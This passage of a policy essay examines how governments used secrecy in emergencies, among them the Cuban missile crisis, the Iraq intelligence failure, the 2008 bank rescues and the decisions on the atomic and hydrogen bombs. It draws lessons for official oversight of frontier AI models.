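The standard example of secrecy working well is the first week of the Cuban missile crisis. On 16 October 1962, aides showed President Kennedy photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He did not tell the public until 22 October. At first he and most of his advisers expected to bomb the sites, but over six days of argument they moved towards a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a chance to back down. Kennedy said afterwards that they would probably have chosen less prudently if they had had to act in the first 24 hours. Americans learned decades later that the Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons and were about four times as large as the CIA had estimated, so an invasion might have started a nuclear war.

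This is a good argument for secrecy but a poor one for speed, because Kennedy used the secrecy to decide slowly. If the news had broken on the first day, public anger might have pushed him into an air strike. He briefed congressional leaders two hours before his speech, and Senators Richard Russell and William Fulbright urged him to invade. Consulting them earlier might have made things worse. But they had just heard the news, and most of Kennedy's own advisers had also wanted to attack at first. The officials who gave Anthropic 90 minutes had secrecy too, but they used little of the time it could have given them.

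Forty years later, secret deliberation failed badly. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies concluded in a classified report that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who had invented his story and whom American officials had hardly met.

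State Department analysts doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and Energy Department specialists thought that some suspicious aluminium tubes were probably for ordinary rockets. The public version of the report left out much of this disagreement. Senators could read the full report in a secure room, but reportedly only about six read beyond the summary.

Even the later accounts were hard to trust, because when records are closed, outsiders depend on whichever insiders choose to talk. Posner and Vermeule point out that the journalist Bob Woodward, who had interviewed President George W. Bush, blamed the intelligence failure on the CIA's director, George Tenet. Ron Suskind, whose main source was Tenet, blamed the White House.

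Kennedy's group had better evidence than the group that judged Iraq. It had photographs, which the US ambassador to the United Nations showed publicly on 25 October. Secretary of State Colin Powell could show the UN only drawings of the laboratories that Curveball had described. A confidential report on an AI model is something like Kennedy's photographs if officials can rerun the company's test and get the same result. If they have only the company's description, it may be as unreliable as Curveball's.

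### How long can the secrecy last?

Kennedy also privately promised Khrushchev that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, and American officials hid the bargain for years. Disclosure would have angered allies and hurt Kennedy politically, so officials had reasons to hide it at the time. But many people came to believe that Khrushchev had simply given in to a show of strength, which was a dangerous lesson for later leaders.

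Most reasons for secrecy about AI apply only for a short time. Officials may need to act quickly, before they explain themselves, but they can brief legislators the next day. A software flaw should stay secret until people have had a fair chance to fix it. Frank discussion may need a few years' privacy, and the Federal Reserve's policy committee has continued to function with its transcripts released after five years.

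Lasting secrecy might be right for the identities of people who report their own mistakes, where it is possible to hide them, and for technical details that stay dangerous because no fix exists, such as a method for making a virus more deadly. Officials can protect both and still tell the public that they have halted a model or begun a megaproject, and under which law. They would have a stronger case for hiding the decision itself if announcing it could cause the harm, as when news of a weak bank starts a run or news of a breakthrough starts a race.

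## What happened when confidential bank information drove the 2008 rescues?

Bank regulators keep their findings about individual banks secret because news that a bank is weak can start a run. In 2008, a few American officials used private information about failing financial firms to commit hundreds of billions of dollars, sometimes overnight. Congress, courts and journalists later obtained much of the record, so outsiders can now judge when secrecy helped the financial system and when it mainly spared officials embarrassment.

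### Why examination results are secret

Examiners rate each US bank from 1 (the best) to 5, based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The law forbids both the bank and the examiners to disclose what examiners learn about it, known as confidential supervisory information, which includes the rating and the report behind it. When some insurers began asking for the ratings before they would cover a bank's directors against lawsuits, the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS reminded banks in their *Interagency Advisory on the Confidentiality of the Supervisory Rating* (2005) that they must refuse, and that anyone who disclosed a rating without permission might face criminal penalties.

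The Federal Reserve's rule, set out in eCFR's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), also covers anything derived from an examination, but not documents a bank prepares for its own business. A bank can therefore tell investors that it has lost money, but not that its examiners think it is badly managed.

A leaked bad rating could make a solvent bank insolvent. Suppose a bank has $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans, and owes its depositors $92 million, which leaves it solvent with $8 million to spare. If depositors withdraw $50 million after the leak, the bank uses up its cash and has to raise another $40 million by selling loans in a hurry. At 80 cents on the dollar, it must sell $50 million of loans, losing $10 million. It then has $40 million in loans and owes $42 million, so it is insolvent even though its borrowers are no less likely to repay than before.

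Customers have pulled their money out of banks after learning that the banks had sought emergency support. In 1932 newspapers published partial lists of American banks that had secretly borrowed from a government lender, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. The economist Sriya Anbil found that the banks on the lists lost 5–7% more of their deposits than borrowers whose names stayed secret. In September 2007 the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked for emergency support, and the next morning customers queued to withdraw their money.

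Secrecy is also supposed to make banks and examiners more candid with each other. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, warned that uncontrolled disclosure would make banks reluctant to share information and examiners reluctant to criticise them.

### Bear Stearns: one night in March

On the evening of Thursday 13 March 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told officials on a conference call that Bear Stearns, an investment bank it supervised, did not have enough money to meet its obligations and expected to file for bankruptcy in the morning. *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures* (Geithner, 2008) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) sent examiners to look at Bear's books overnight. At 5 a.m. Timothy Geithner, then the New York Fed's president, and officials from the Treasury and the Federal Reserve Board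 in Washington agreed to lend Bear money through another bank, JPMorgan Chase, to keep it in business until the weekend.

On Sunday JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear for $2 a share. The New York Fed agreed to lend about $29 billion against $30 billion of Bear's assets, with JPMorgan bearing the first $1 billion of any loss. The Fed relied on section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which let it lend to firms other than banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), nobody had used the clause in more than 70 years.

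The clause normally required five Fed governors to approve a loan, but LawFuel noted an exception that let fewer do so if the available members were unanimous. The World Socialist Web Site (2008), citing the minutes, reported that the Board used this exception because it could not gather five governors in time. Fewer than five governors therefore made one of the largest lending decisions in the Fed's history.

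Officials had little exclusive information in this case. Traders had heard rumours about Bear for days, and it was failing because they were already withdrawing their money. The public didn't know that the government was about to take on part of the risk until the companies announced the deal on Sunday. Geithner explained the reasons to a Senate committee less than three weeks later. In June, the Fed released the minutes of its two main meetings, and CFO, a magazine for finance executives, summarised them.

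Bear Stearns is therefore a fairly good example of acting first and explaining later. Congress could not have debated the loan between Thursday evening and Friday morning. But it then had six months to create a safer way to close a failing investment bank, and officials never formally asked for one. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson later said Congress would not have agreed before a worse crisis.

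### Lehman Brothers: a decision that officials still have to explain

After Bear's collapse, staff from the Fed and the SEC worked inside Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, and ran tests that showed it would run short of money in a crisis. The public did not see the results. Over the weekend of 13–14 September, Paulson and Geithner tried to persuade other banks to rescue Lehman. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009 to investigate the causes of the crisis, concluded in its final account, *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), that the banks failed to agree, that two last-minute deals fell through, and that the government decided against a rescue for financial, political, practical and philosophical reasons. Lehman filed for bankruptcy that Monday.

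The Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, told the commission that Lehman would have failed even with a loan, costing taxpayers tens of billions of dollars. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's lawyer, testified that regulators had no legal power to help because Lehman lacked enough collateral, according to the Associated Press (2010). But the commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, thought officials had made "a conscious policy decision" over several months, as quoted in HousingWire's *Crisis panel chair*. A New York Fed planning document from 10 September supports his doubts, because it listed issues to settle before the banks met, such as shareholder and regulatory approval, but did not list a lack of legal power.

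Officials also gave a different reason at the time for letting Lehman fail. On 23 September Bernanke told senators that investors had had time to prepare for it. In his memoir, *The Courage to Act* (2015), he wrote that he and Paulson had agreed to be vague in front of Congress about whether they could have saved Lehman, because admitting that they couldn't might have frightened investors in other weak firms. That fear was reasonable, but they were asking Congress for $700 billion that same week, and legislators needed to know what the Fed could do without a new law.

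### AIG: $85 billion on borrowed terms

On 16 September the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to American International Group (AIG), a giant insurer. AIG had sold banks credit default swaps, contracts that worked like insurance on mortgage-related securities. As the securities lost value, AIG had to hand over more and more cash as collateral and was about to run out.

The Fed did not supervise AIG, so it had no examination files on the company. According to the *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011) by GAO, Congress's audit office, estimates of AIG's cash needs rose from $20–40 billion on 11–12 September to $35–124 billion on 14 September. Fed officials later said that state insurance regulators had assured them a private rescue was coming, but the state regulators denied it. The lack of reliable information was a bigger problem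 for this secret decision than too much exclusive information.

Paulson, Bernanke and Geithner agreed on the loan to AIG in a conference call on Tuesday morning, and the Fed's Board approved it later that day under section 13(3). They told congressional leaders that evening and then announced it. In *Statement of Neil Barofsky*, Barofsky (2010), the inspector general of the government's rescue programme, found that the New York Fed had made no plan of its own because it expected a private rescue. When private lenders withdrew, it adopted most of the terms they had been discussing, including an interest rate above 11% and ownership of about 80% of the company. Within days officials realised that the interest was so high it could help cause AIG to fail.

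Officials were partly responsible for the rush to lend to AIG, though defenders of quick decisions can say that a bad loan was still better than another Lehman, and that officials could change the terms, which they did. GAO found that staff had been weighing a loan since 2 September, although Board officials said nobody had completed a written recommendation. The Fed also kept no comprehensive record of why it thought section 13(3) allowed each AIG loan. Its officials told GAO that the evidence was well understood at the time, but the lack of a record made it much harder for anyone else to check their reasoning later.

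### Full payment for the banks, and silence about it

AIG kept losing cash, so in November the New York Fed decided to end many of AIG's swaps. It set up a company, Maiden Lane III, to buy the securities that AIG had insured. The banks received $27.1 billion for them and kept $35 billion of collateral that AIG had already handed over. The total of $62.1 billion was the securities' full face value, although their market value was about 48 cents on the dollar.

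The New York Fed had telephoned eight of the largest banks over two days to ask for a discount. The Swiss bank UBS offered 2% if the others did the same, but they refused. A 2% discount from every bank would have saved about $1.2 billion. Barofsky criticised officials for making the talks voluntary and insisting on treating all the banks the same, which gave each bank a veto.

Baxter (2010), in *Factors Affecting Efforts to Limit Payments to AIG Counterparties*, defended the payments. AIG was due to announce a $25 billion loss on 10 November, and without a solution by then, rating agencies would downgrade it and set off more demands for cash. The banks knew the Fed would not let AIG fail, so the Fed had little to bargain with. Baxter also thought that threatening the banks with regulatory action would have been an abuse of power. His arguments about the deadline and the abuse of power are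 persuasive, but neither explains why the public should not have known what the banks received.

The day after the Fed announced the deal, a New York Fed official edited a draft document to remove a sentence revealing full payment. He wrote to colleagues that they did not want to disclose it "unless absolutely necessary". The email appears in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Public Disclosure As A Last Resort* (2010), a report by Republican staff hostile to the rescue. The New York Fed's lawyers also crossed out a sentence about full payment in AIG's draft filing to the SEC. When the SEC asked for the list of banks and securities, the New York Fed first tried to avoid handing over a copy, then got the SEC to keep it in an area for national security files.

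GAO reached the milder conclusion that the New York Fed had influenced AIG's filings without directing what they disclosed. It also found a respectable reason for keeping part of the list secret, because traders who knew exactly which securities Maiden Lane III owned might offer less for them, and taxpayers would lose money. But that reason did not apply to the banks' names. GAO found that officials were also worried that Congress could request whatever AIG filed with the SEC, and a wish to keep information from Congress is hard to justify as protection against a run.

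In its *Letter to Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner* (2009), POGO, a group that monitors government, complained that the secrecy had led many people to suspect favouritism, especially towards Goldman Sachs. AIG named the banks in March 2009, the month of the letter, after demands from Congress (PropertyCasualty360, *AIG Reveals Beneficiaries of Bailout Funds on Derivatives*, 2009). Fed officials had warned that the names could destabilise AIG and the markets, but Barofsky found no sign that they did and remarked that "the sky did not fall". He was right about March, but by then the government had supported AIG for six months and owned most of it, so the episode doesn't prove that publishing the names in November would have been safe.

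### Three pages for $700 billion

The FCIC described Lehman's bankruptcy as the beginning of the worst market disruption in the United States since the Second World War. On 18 September Paulson and Bernanke privately warned congressional leaders that the financial system might collapse within days. On 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a draft law, about three pages long, that would have let the Treasury Secretary hold up to $700 billion of mortgage-related assets at any one time. His decisions would have been "non-reviewable and committed to agency discretion", so no court could have overturned them. He would have had up to three months after the first purchase to make his first report to Congress. A Treasury spokeswoman told Forbes that the $700 billion was not based on any particular data and that officials had wanted a really large number.

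Legislators could not check the warning, but they could see markets falling and could change the bill. They negotiated a much longer version that released the money in stages and allowed courts to review the Secretary's decisions. It also created a congressional oversight panel and the office of special inspector general, which Barofsky later held. The House rejected this version by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September, and the Dow Jones share index fell about 7% that day. After the Senate added tax breaks and higher deposit insurance, the House passed the bill by 263 votes to 171 on 3 October.

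Congress improved the law considerably in 13 days of debate, less time than the June 2026 order against Anthropic stayed in force. The main benefit came from the first week's negotiations, since the rejection added few safeguards and was followed by a severe fall in the market. The Treasury's draft did not provide for a special inspector general, and without one the public might never have learned much of what Barofsky found.

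Congress had less control over how the money was used. Paulson had asked for it to buy bad assets, but within two weeks of the law's passage he decided to buy shares in banks instead, which a broad clause in the law allowed. When legislators grant emergency powers based on a private briefing, officials may use those powers for something else, even if the legislators carefully debated the original plan.

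### Nine banks and a merger

On 13 October Paulson called the heads of nine large banks to the Treasury to meet with him, Bernanke and Geithner. By evening all nine had agreed to accept a total of $125 billion. The officials' talking points, which the campaign group Judicial Watch later obtained, included a warning that if a bank declined the money, its regulator would require it to accept. The officials were effectively giving orders, unlike those who met bank chiefs in April 2026 to discuss Anthropic's Mythos.

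Officials had a good reason to include strong banks. If only weak banks had taken the money, accepting it would have revealed their condition, much as publishing a bad examination rating would. Paulson and the regulators publicly called the nine banks healthy, but Barofsky's office reported a year later that officials had been worried about some of them. Citigroup needed another $20 billion within six weeks. Officials could have protected the weak banks by refusing to discuss individual banks, without giving a misleading assurance about all nine.

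Bank of America, one of the nine, had agreed to buy another, Merrill Lynch. Its shareholders approved the purchase on 5 December. In mid-December its chief executive, Kenneth Lewis, told officials that Merrill's losses were growing quickly and that he might withdraw. Paulson warned him that the Fed could remove him and his board if he withdrew. Officials also promised more support but would not put it in writing. Lewis told his directors that a letter of any substance would have required public disclosure, which they did not want.

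The merger went ahead on 1 January 2009. On 16 January the public learned that Merrill had lost more than $15 billion in three months and that the government was giving Bank of America another $20 billion and a guarantee on $118 billion of assets. Bernanke and Paulson told Congress that abandoning the merger would have endangered both firms and the financial system. They may have been right, but the shareholders, who owned the bank, did not know what its managers and the government were negotiating. In 2012 Bank of America agreed to pay $2.43 billion to settle their lawsuit.

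### How the facts came out

The table shows how long officials had some of the most important information before the public did.

| Information | When officials had it | When the public got it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the Bear Stearns loan | March 2008 | April 2008 | Senate hearing |
| Names of the banks AIG paid | November 2008 | March 2009 | AIG, after pressure from Congress |
| Paulson's warning to Lewis | December 2008 | April 2009 | New York's attorney general |
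| Doubts about some of the nine banks | October 2008 | October 2009 | Barofsky's office |
| Securities and prices in the AIG deal | November 2008 | January 2010 | A congressman, then AIG |
| Borrowers from the Fed's emergency programmes | From December 2007 | December 2010 | A new law |
| Many borrowers from its ordinary lending to banks | From 2007 | March 2011 | Lawsuits |

Congressman Darrell Issa, the senior Republican on the committee investigating AIG, released the full list after a hearing, and AIG then published it too, according to Informa Insurance News 24's *AIG Releases Details of Problem Derivatives*. The SEC had earlier agreed to keep some of the details secret until 2018, according to the headline of GlobalCapital's *SEC Keeps AIG Info Secret Until 2018*.

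The last disclosure came after the longest fight. In May 2008 Bloomberg asked the Fed under the Freedom of Information Act for details of its loans to banks, and sued in November. The Fed replied that naming borrowers could cause the runs that its loans were meant to prevent. Bloomberg won in a district court in 2009 and in an appeals court in 2010, and in March 2011 the Supreme Court declined to hear the banks' appeal. The Fed then released about 29,000 pages. Bloomberg calculated that the Fed's lending had peaked at about $1.2 trillion on one day in December 2008 and that banks had earned roughly $13 billion from its low rates. Bernanke complained to senators about errors in press accounts of the lending.

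No bank suffered a run because of the release, but most of the loans were more than two years old by then. This outcome supports delayed publication but doesn't show whether immediate publication would have been safe. The delay also did harm, because Congress passed its main reform of the financial system in July 2010, before it had either set of names.

### What Congress changed

That reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, kept the Fed's emergency lending power but limited it. Under the new section 13(3), the Fed can lend only through programmes open to a broad group of borrowers, and the Treasury Secretary must approve each programme in advance. GAO noted that the law excludes programmes set up to help a single company avoid bankruptcy, so the Fed could not repeat the AIG loan in the same form.

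The Fed must report to Congress within seven days of authorising emergency help, giving its justification, the recipient, the amount and the main terms, and must then send updates every 30 days. The chairman can ask that some details, including borrowers' names, go only to the leaders of two congressional committees. The Fed publishes the names of emergency borrowers a year after the programme ends, and the names of banks that took ordinary loans after about two years. The Act also required the Fed to publish details of the crisis loans by December 2010 and GAO to audit them.

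These rules treat the decision, the reasons and the names separately. Congress learns of the decision almost immediately, while the borrower has at least a year to recover before the public learns its name. The compromise seems sensible, although it gives legislators no vote before the money goes out. The ban on helping single companies is more doubtful, since the next large firm to fail may be the only one in trouble. Dodd-Frank addressed this by creating a procedure for winding up such a firm, which Baxter had argued was urgently needed.

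### Silicon Valley Bank: the files after seven weeks

In March 2023 regulators had to apply the new rules during a much faster bank run. Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on Wednesday 8 March. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and asked for another $100 billion on Friday, when regulators closed the bank. By Sunday evening, officials at the Fed, the FDIC (which insures deposits) and the Treasury had decided to protect all the bank's depositors, including those above the insurance limit. The Fed also created a lending programme open to all eligible banks, as Dodd-Frank required.

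Investors could already see in the bank's published accounts that its bonds had lost about $15 billion in market value, nearly as much as its capital. Secret examination findings did not start the run. In 2021, examiners had found serious weaknesses in how the bank managed its cash, and by the time it failed it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, but investors could not see this. On 28 April, seven weeks after the failure, the Fed published a critical review of its own supervision, along with many of the confidential files.

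The files showed that examiners had identified many of the bank's problems but were slow to force it to fix them. Secrecy protected the bank from a run for a while, but it also protected the supervisors from criticism when criticism might have helped. After the bank failed, there was no run left to prevent, so the Fed could publish the files with little harm. The Fed chose to publish them, but a less confident regulator might not have.

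Regulators now doubt whether so much secrecy is necessary. In an August 2026 proposal, the OCC said that current practice "over prioritizes confidentiality" and makes it harder for the public to hold the agency accountable. But its changes would mainly let banks share examination findings with affiliates, possible merger partners and prospective senior executives. The FDIC has proposed lifting most restrictions on information more than 25 years old, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). Under either proposal, depositors would still learn little about a bank that is currently failing.

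### Did the officials make the right decisions?

Officials defended the rescues mainly by describing what they had prevented. Bernanke said the Fed had helped AIG because it saw no other way to avoid risking a catastrophic collapse, even though doing so damaged the Fed's reputation. On the weekend of the Bear Stearns deal, the Fed had also used its emergency power to open a lending programme for major investment banks. Geithner told the Senate that Congress had put this power in the law for a reason and that not using it then would have been irresponsible. In 2010, as Treasury Secretary, he said that the government could not have prevented AIG's default without helping it pay its debts in full, and that he had played no part in the decision to hide the payments (Insurance Journal's *No Effective Legal Means* (2010)).

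The government got most of the money back. By the Treasury's count, it recovered about $275 billion from $245 billion invested in banks, and the Treasury and the Fed together gained $22.7 billion on AIG. The AIG figure depends on what is included. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* (2017) put the cash loss on the rescue programme's part of the aid at $12.52 billion. The emergency powers also proved temporary. The Service's *Financial Turmoil* records that the Fed's emergency programmes had all expired by the end of June 2010.

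Repayment does not show that the price was fair, since a private investor would have demanded much more for taking such risks in 2008. It also does not show whether gentler or harsher terms would have worked. But even Barofsky accepted that officials rescued AIG because they feared a disaster worse than Lehman's collapse. He mainly objected to their poor preparation, weak bargaining and secrecy about public money.

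There is good support in the record for deciding overnight in private and explaining the decision within weeks, but much less for hiding the terms after the money had gone out. Officials usually overestimated the harm disclosure would do, though the evidence for this comes mostly from disclosures made after the worst of the panic.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

The argument for keeping bank ratings secret to prevent runs applies poorly to AI, except where a model has found flaws in a bank's own systems. Publishing a bank's rating can cause the failure it warns about, because depositors act on it, whereas publishing a finding that a model is good at hacking does not make the model any better at it. Publication may alert criminals or rivals, but that is a different danger, and it depends on how much they learn that they could not discover themselves. Bad news about a frontier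 developer might also frighten its investors, but a falling share price does not justify the government keeping a dangerous capability secret.

Much information about banks is also public. The 2005 advisory told banks to refer insurers seeking information to quarterly financial reports, private credit ratings and published enforcement orders. US regulators keep their evidence secret but must normally publish their final orders against banks, although they can delay publication for a while if it would endanger the bank. The Commerce Department, by contrast, does not publish "is informed" letters such as the one it sent to Anthropic.

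Regulators can also publish results without naming the banks. About 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets counted as well managed in a recent Fed report (Campbell (2026), *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). CAISSI could publish how many models had failed a safety test, though with so few frontier developers, readers might guess which ones. In July 2026 bank regulators also said they would limit how they send and store the most sensitive examination data, partly by reviewing it at the bank (Sanneh (2026), *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). Officials could likewise inspect AI test results at the company, which would leave fewer copies for spies to steal.

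The biggest difference between the bank rescues and decisions about AI is that officials can measure a bank's losses in dollars. Accountants follow common rules for reporting those losses, and a lender can demand collateral in case it is wrong. Even so, the highest estimate of AIG's needs more than tripled in three days. Experts have no comparable unit for how dangerous a model is, and in June 2026 they could not agree on whether Amazon's jailbreak mattered. Officials deciding about AI in secret would probably make larger errors than officials did in 2008, and outsiders would find those errors harder to detect.

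The people making the measurements are also less experienced. The OCC has supervised banks since 1863, and its examiners have a legal right to see a bank's books. CAISI's predecessor dates from 2023, and its access to unreleased models depends largely on the companies' cooperation. A new institution needs more outside checking than an old one, but the officials who review AI models have so far received less of it than bank examiners.

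Most of the 2008 decisions were to lend money or buy shares, and the government could end these arrangements by collecting its money or selling its stake. The June order showed that a short halt to one model can be reversed in roughly the same way. A secret programme to build transformative AI would create a technology that nobody could undo. The closest precedents for such a programme are weapons projects.

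## What do secret weapons projects show about secret AI megaprojects?

The Manhattan Project began with a private letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Albert Einstein signed the letter, which the physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted. It warned that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible and hinted that Germany was working on one. Ten years later, a private debate that was also about what a rival might build led to the hydrogen bomb. Both decisions are now well documented, so the records show what secrecy achieved and who was excluded.

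### How Congress paid for a bomb it did not know about

Roosevelt approved the full project on 28 December 1942, and it eventually cost more than $2 billion (roughly $30 billion in today's money), according to the government history *The Manhattan Project*. At first the War Department used funds that Congress had voted for the Army Corps of Engineers and for a vague purpose called "expediting production". By 1944 it needed more than it could divert, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson and a few colleagues told the leaders of the House and Senate about the bomb and asked them to hide the money.

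Congress approved $800 million that year, again under the label "expediting production". Only seven or eight members knew what the money was for, as the reporter Catie Edmondson explained in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. An official telephoned one senator an hour before the secret briefing to invite him, and told him not to tell even his staff. Edmondson read the floor debates and found nobody who had questioned the clause.

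Other members noticed anyway, because the project employed about 120,000 people and some of these workers wrote to their representatives. In his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson reported that Albert Engel, a Republican on the subcommittee that approved army spending, had heard stories of waste and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel that the project was the department's most important, but that even he, Patterson, did not know its nature. He suggested showing Engel the project's spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being".

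Harry Truman had no more success as a senator, when he led a committee that investigated waste in war production. In June 1943 Stimson telephoned to ask him to stop inquiring about a plant at Pasco, in Washington State, and Truman agreed. When his committee later decided to visit the plant, the War Department refused. Truman became vice president without knowing about the bomb. He got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after Roosevelt's death made him president and less than four months before Hiroshima.

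Congress kept the power to refuse the money, which Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but almost none of its members could use it. Stimson did have to tell somebody in Congress about the project to get the money, and he might otherwise have told no one there.

### What the secrecy achieved

The Manhattan Project had a good reason for secrecy in 1942, because a public debate would have revealed to Germany that its enemies thought a bomb was possible. But the Germans had made little progress, which the Allies learned only from an intelligence mission in 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). By then the factories were running and the project had a new purpose, the war against Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left late that year because the original reason for the bomb had disappeared, but hardly anyone followed him. A megaproject that starts because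 of a mistaken fear may not stop when officials discover the mistake.

Secrecy worked much less well against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. Stalin knew about the project before Truman did. Yet the project's security staff opened more than 1,500 investigations into leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014).

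Without the secrecy, the Soviet Union would still have learned more, and sooner. But Fuchs was an insider with permission to see the designs, so telling another twenty members of Congress about the project's existence and purpose would not have given him any new information.

Public debate about how to control atomic energy began after the war. The War Department supported a bill that would have given a new commission sweeping powers, but many of the project's scientists objected, as *The Manhattan Project* recounts. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission, a General Advisory Committee of scientists, and a Joint Committee of Congress that the commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". The Act also automatically made almost all information about nuclear weapons secret.

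The Joint Committee had a legal right to information but did not always receive it. *To the Grave*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reports that when members asked how many nuclear weapons the country had and where they were, Secretary of Defense George Marshall refused to tell them. A law that requires officials to inform a committee on AI could fail in the same way if they decide that a secret is too important to share.

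### The hydrogen bomb

An ordinary atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which officials in 1949 called the "Super", uses an atomic bomb to make hydrogen atoms fuse. Its designers can make it almost as powerful as they like by adding cheap fuel. After the Soviet test, several prominent physicists and Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, wanted to build a hydrogen bomb as fast as possible.

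The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. The General Advisory Committee (1949) completed a secret report on 30 October, in which the eight members at the meeting unanimously opposed a crash programme. They thought a concentrated effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but feared that the bomb could become "a weapon of genocide". Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They argued that existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

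The committee also asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement. It said the statement could identify the main fuel and describe how much destruction the bomb would cause, but should leave out how to ignite it.

The commissioners opposed the Super by three to two. But in a memorandum to Truman, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, all five agreed that public discussion was inescapable, necessary and desirable. They wrote that a general discussion would give away no secrets because the basic physics was so well known. They warned that if the president said nothing, people would debate the bomb anyway, on the basis of leaks and guesses. One of them, Henry Smyth, added that Truman could reverse a refusal more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

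Truman kept the question secret and gave it to a committee of three: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. They met only twice. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that most of the people officials asked for advice were "flying blind". Even George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had.

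The secret was already out by then. On 1 November Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee, had argued in a television debate that there was not too much atomic secrecy, because scientists were longing to reveal the "top secret" that they were trying to make a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. Wellerstein (2021), in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*, doubts that Johnson revealed it on purpose. The Washington Post reported the remark on 18 November, and longer newspaper articles followed in January.

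Truman was furious and wanted to decide before public pressure forced him to. In a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, the committee of three brought him a two-page recommendation to go ahead, and he did not read the supporting analysis. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when everyone nodded, he said there was no choice.

The same day, Truman (1950) announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that he had told the commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In a secret letter to Lilienthal, he forbade officials to publish anything more without his approval. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort. The public therefore knew of the decision but not its scale, and could not read the advisory committee's report until 1974. An announcement can turn a deep secret into a shallow one and still leave out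 most of what people would need to judge the decision.

### Would an open debate have changed anything?

Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the two options he saw, developing the hydrogen bomb or giving it up unilaterally. But nobody offered him a third option, an agreement with the Soviet Union not to test such weapons. The United States could have used detectors to monitor compliance without inspectors on Soviet soil, and theoretical research could have continued. Fermi and Rabi had come close to proposing this, but nobody asked them to develop the idea. The advisers kept their report secret and did little lobbying, while the bomb's supporters wrote directly to the president.

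In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York, who had run a nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated how much the United States would have risked by waiting to develop the hydrogen bomb. He supposed that it held back in 1950, then began a crash programme after the Soviet Union tested a smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953. The table shows when each country would have tested its first true hydrogen bomb.

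| Case | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| US waits, worst plausible result | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| US waits, most probable result | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

York expected the Soviet Union to take longer in the most probable case, because Soviet scientists would not have had the American test of 1952 to show them that a much bigger bomb was possible. Even in the worst case, he argued, the two countries would have finished within months of each other, and the United States would still have had far more ordinary atomic bombs. He put the chance of an arms agreement at much less than even, but thought that chance was worth a small risk.

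The record also gives strong reason not to expect much from publicity. According to Lilienthal's diary, Truman told him that people had become so excited since the senator's remark that he had no alternative but to go ahead. Wellerstein notes that Congress and the public strongly favoured the bomb. The Joint Committee, which was supposed to oversee the programme, had wanted the bomb more than the commission did. Soviet leaders showed no sign of hesitating over their own. An open debate might well have produced the same decision.

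But the public was reacting to a leak that revealed a frightening weapon but not the arguments against it. The commissioners had predicted this. If Truman had published the statement his advisers wanted, people would at least have heard that the scientists who knew most about the bomb opposed it. A month of hearings would have delayed a five-year programme by less than 2%.

A public debate would probably not have exposed the technical errors, because the calculations that revealed them required classified data. According to a secret history that the physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952, described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, nearly every important assumption about the Super proved wrong within months of Truman's decision. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design only in 1951. Outsiders could have contributed more to the political question of whether to seek an agreement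 first.

### Proposals for an AI Manhattan Project

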